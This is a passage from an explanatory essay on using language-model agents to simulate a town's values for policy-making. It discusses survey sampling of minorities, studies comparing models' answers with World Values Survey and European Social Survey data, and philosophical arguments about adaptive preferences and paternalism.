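Suppose 20 per cent of a town's residents are devout, with an average tradition score of 5.5, and the rest are secular, with an average of 3.0. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The town's average is 3.5, a score that is unusual in the secular group and almost unknown in the devout one. If every agent receives 3.5, the simulation will leave out the strong objections that devout residents would have to a proposal such as building over the churchyard.

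Drawing agents' scores from a single bell curve with the right average and standard deviation would also misrepresent the town. Only 9 per cent of agents would score above 5, compared with about 17 per cent of real residents. To match the town, the modeller would have to draw scores for the two groups separately or copy actual respondents.

Copying helps only if the survey reached the minority. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a country will supply about 15 people to a random sample of 1,500. If the group's scores on a value have a standard deviation of 1, its average score will have a typical error of about 0.26. A group that makes up 0.1 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of supplying nobody, even if its members are as willing to take part as everyone else.

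Dividing the population into more groups doesn't guarantee that minority views are represented. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that a majority profile leaves out minority perspectives, and that people who share such a perspective may not share an age, income or religion. Tenants who have fought the same eviction could be an example. Census tables wouldn't identify them, so averages by age and education would hide their shared view, just as a national average would.

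### What the language model adds

Tao and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence by placing five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They asked each model to answer the map's ten questions as "an average human being", varying the wording for all but the oldest model. The average survey respondent is near the centre of the map, but GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and about four units from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, while their positions on the traditional versus secular axis varied.

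Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. The table shows GPT-4o's distance from the real position before and after this change.

| Country | Average human being | Person from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of 107 countries and territories | 2.42 | 1.57 |

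The instruction improved the match for 71 per cent of countries and territories but made it much worse for some, including those the model had matched almost perfectly without it. For example, GPT-4o matched Finnish values much less closely when it answered as a Finn than when it answered as a human being of no stated nationality.

Later work found a similar imbalance in newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models including GPT-5 with human answers to 144 WVS questions, scoring the match from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar, and it did not match China especially well. Its score of 0.89 for Chile isn't evidence of special knowledge of Chileans, because the average of all human answers came even closer to Chile's. Asking in the language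 of the country's own questionnaire improved the match in over 82 per cent of comparisons. Choosing a model made for the region is less dependable, since *Fluent but Foreign* concludes that even regional models lack cultural alignment.

Language models do not always tilt towards the West. Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, in *Measuring the Machine* (2026). On a question about having homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

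Wightman and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for Europe. They compared ten models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, with 50,116 respondents to the 2023/24 ESS. The 47 questions included the PVQ-21 and others on trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, without a persona, and the researchers took its most common answer. The main analysis left out eight question versions that at least one model had always refused to answer. They scored each respondent's match with each model as follows:

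match on one question = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

A respondent who chose 2 on a six-point question where the model chose 4 would score 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. The models' averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The next table shows how far apart some groups were, averaged over the ten models.

| Better matched | Worse matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
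| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People finding it hardest to manage | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

A difference of 0.090 amounts to about half a step on a six-point question, averaged over the whole set. The match was best for Scandinavian and central European countries and worst for some Balkan and Baltic countries. It was also better for people with more education, higher incomes and more interest in politics. But it was better for people on farms or in the countryside than for those living anywhere else, and it was good for both the lightest and the heaviest internet users. These results don't fit a simple picture in which models reflect urban people who spend a lot of time online.

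The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social make-up, so Bulgaria's low score isn't simply due to Bulgarians being poorer or more religious. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in individual match scores, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 per cent. On the PVQ-21 alone, country explained much less for most models, as one would expect if Europeans differ more by country in their views on gay rights or the European Parliament than in their basic values.

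The overall scores are a poor guide to choosing a model, because a model can score well by answering near the middle of the scale. Suppose a question has five possible answers and a fifth of respondents choose each. A model that always answers 3 is an average of 1.2 steps from respondents' answers and scores 0.76. A model that always answers 5 is an average of two steps away and scores 0.60, although each model matches a fifth of respondents exactly. Wightman and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models that tend to answer mid-scale, but their appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7. These three models have the highest scores. The researchers also scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint, and found that this effect couldn't explain the main differences between social groups.

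These ten models were tested without personas, so the study shows the tendencies a model has before it is given one. Those tendencies can appear wherever a persona leaves something unspecified. Guan and colleagues gave their agents profiles with facts such as age, religion and education, but no value scores, and most agents began with a random opinion on whether AI would cause mass unemployment. When equal numbers of influential agents disagreed or were neutral, the population drifted to neutral instead of disagreement. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the population's prior leaning towards agreeing with the statement. Since the starting opinions were random, that leaning must have come from how the language model interpreted the profiles.

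A modeller can't correct for these tendencies by shifting every agent's values a fixed distance away from Scandinavia's, because the error may be in the opposite direction when agents are given personas. In Atif and colleagues' conversations, the agents ended up too traditional and too close to survival values. The only safe check is to compare the agents' answers with real people's, group by group.

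### Should policy follow the values people state?

Even if a simulation passed every such check and reproduced residents' stated values exactly, a city might make a mistake by choosing the policy that best satisfied those values, because people's circumstances can shape what they want.

The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference has shifted without his noticing, to spare him frustration, so he is neither lying nor deliberately choosing to want less. Elster asked why anyone should treat satisfying such a preference as a measure of welfare.

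The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want only what seems possible, so a survey can make their situation look tolerable. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme informed them. Both conclude that policy should consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or take part in politics, as well as what they say they want.

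Inglehart holds that insecurity makes people put order and stable prices first. If so, many agents in a simulated poor district will give low priority to having a say in decisions. A planner who took this ranking as final could leave the residents out of decisions, keep them insecure, and find the same priorities in the next survey.

Inglehart's materialists differ from Elster's fox, who devalues what he can't have, because they care most about what they lack. Someone who puts affordable food first may want free speech just as much as a richer neighbour does, but she has to choose between them to answer the question. Schwartz argues that people show both patterns, giving less weight to most values when they can't pursue them but more weight to security and power when they are deprived of them. So a low self-direction score from a woman whose family makes all her decisions is weaker evidence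 of what would be good for her than a high security score is for a man who has just lost his job.

Planners might dismiss any value they dislike as adaptive. Overriding what people say they value is paternalistic, and the people overridden would usually be poor, religious or female. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses veiled Sufi women in Delhi who resent some of the restrictions on them but also see the veil as a mark of propriety and standing in their community. Treating them as dupes would ignore their reasoning about a limited set of options. Comfortable people's values also have causes, and free speech isn't discredited if someone prizes it because they grew up in safety. Planners therefore can't tell whether a value deserves respect from its origin alone.

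Nussbaum proposes guaranteeing everyone certain opportunities and letting people decide whether to use them. For example, a city can offer optional evening classes to women who say they don't want any. This respects their stated values more than forcing a change would, and more than using a low survey score as a reason to offer nothing.

The paternalism objection is a good reason for modellers not to replace agents' scores with the ones they supposedly ought to have. But modellers can reasonably run a second version in which financially insecure agents receive the scores of otherwise similar respondents who are secure. If the preferred policy changes, the city has a question to ask its residents. The second version doesn't show what residents would really want, since secure and insecure people may differ in many other ways.

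A simulation is easiest to defend when it helps work out the consequences of a goal people have already agreed on. It could compare 50 bus timetables and find three worth showing to residents, or reveal that a curfew would strand night-shift workers. Mistakes in such cases are fairly easy to notice and reverse. Guan and colleagues recommend similar restraint with their own agents. They regard the agents' behaviour as a source of hypotheses to test, not as a substitute for human participants.

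People need a direct say when a decision affects their basic rights, would be hard to undo, or falls mainly on people the surveys missed. Barcelona shouldn't use agents based on people with homes to decide how homeless people register for healthcare. People also need a direct say when the dispute is about what the city should aim for. Residents may have an objection that no questionnaire anticipated, and they may change their minds after hearing one another. They also value being consulted for its own sake, which an accurate prediction of their answers can't replace.

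Consultation can also be skewed, since the people who come to a public meeting may be less representative than a random sample. A simulation can help by showing whose values affect the result. If support for a shelter depends on how a few hundred recent immigrants weigh security against universalism, and the survey reached only six of them, the city should send interviewers to that group before it decides.
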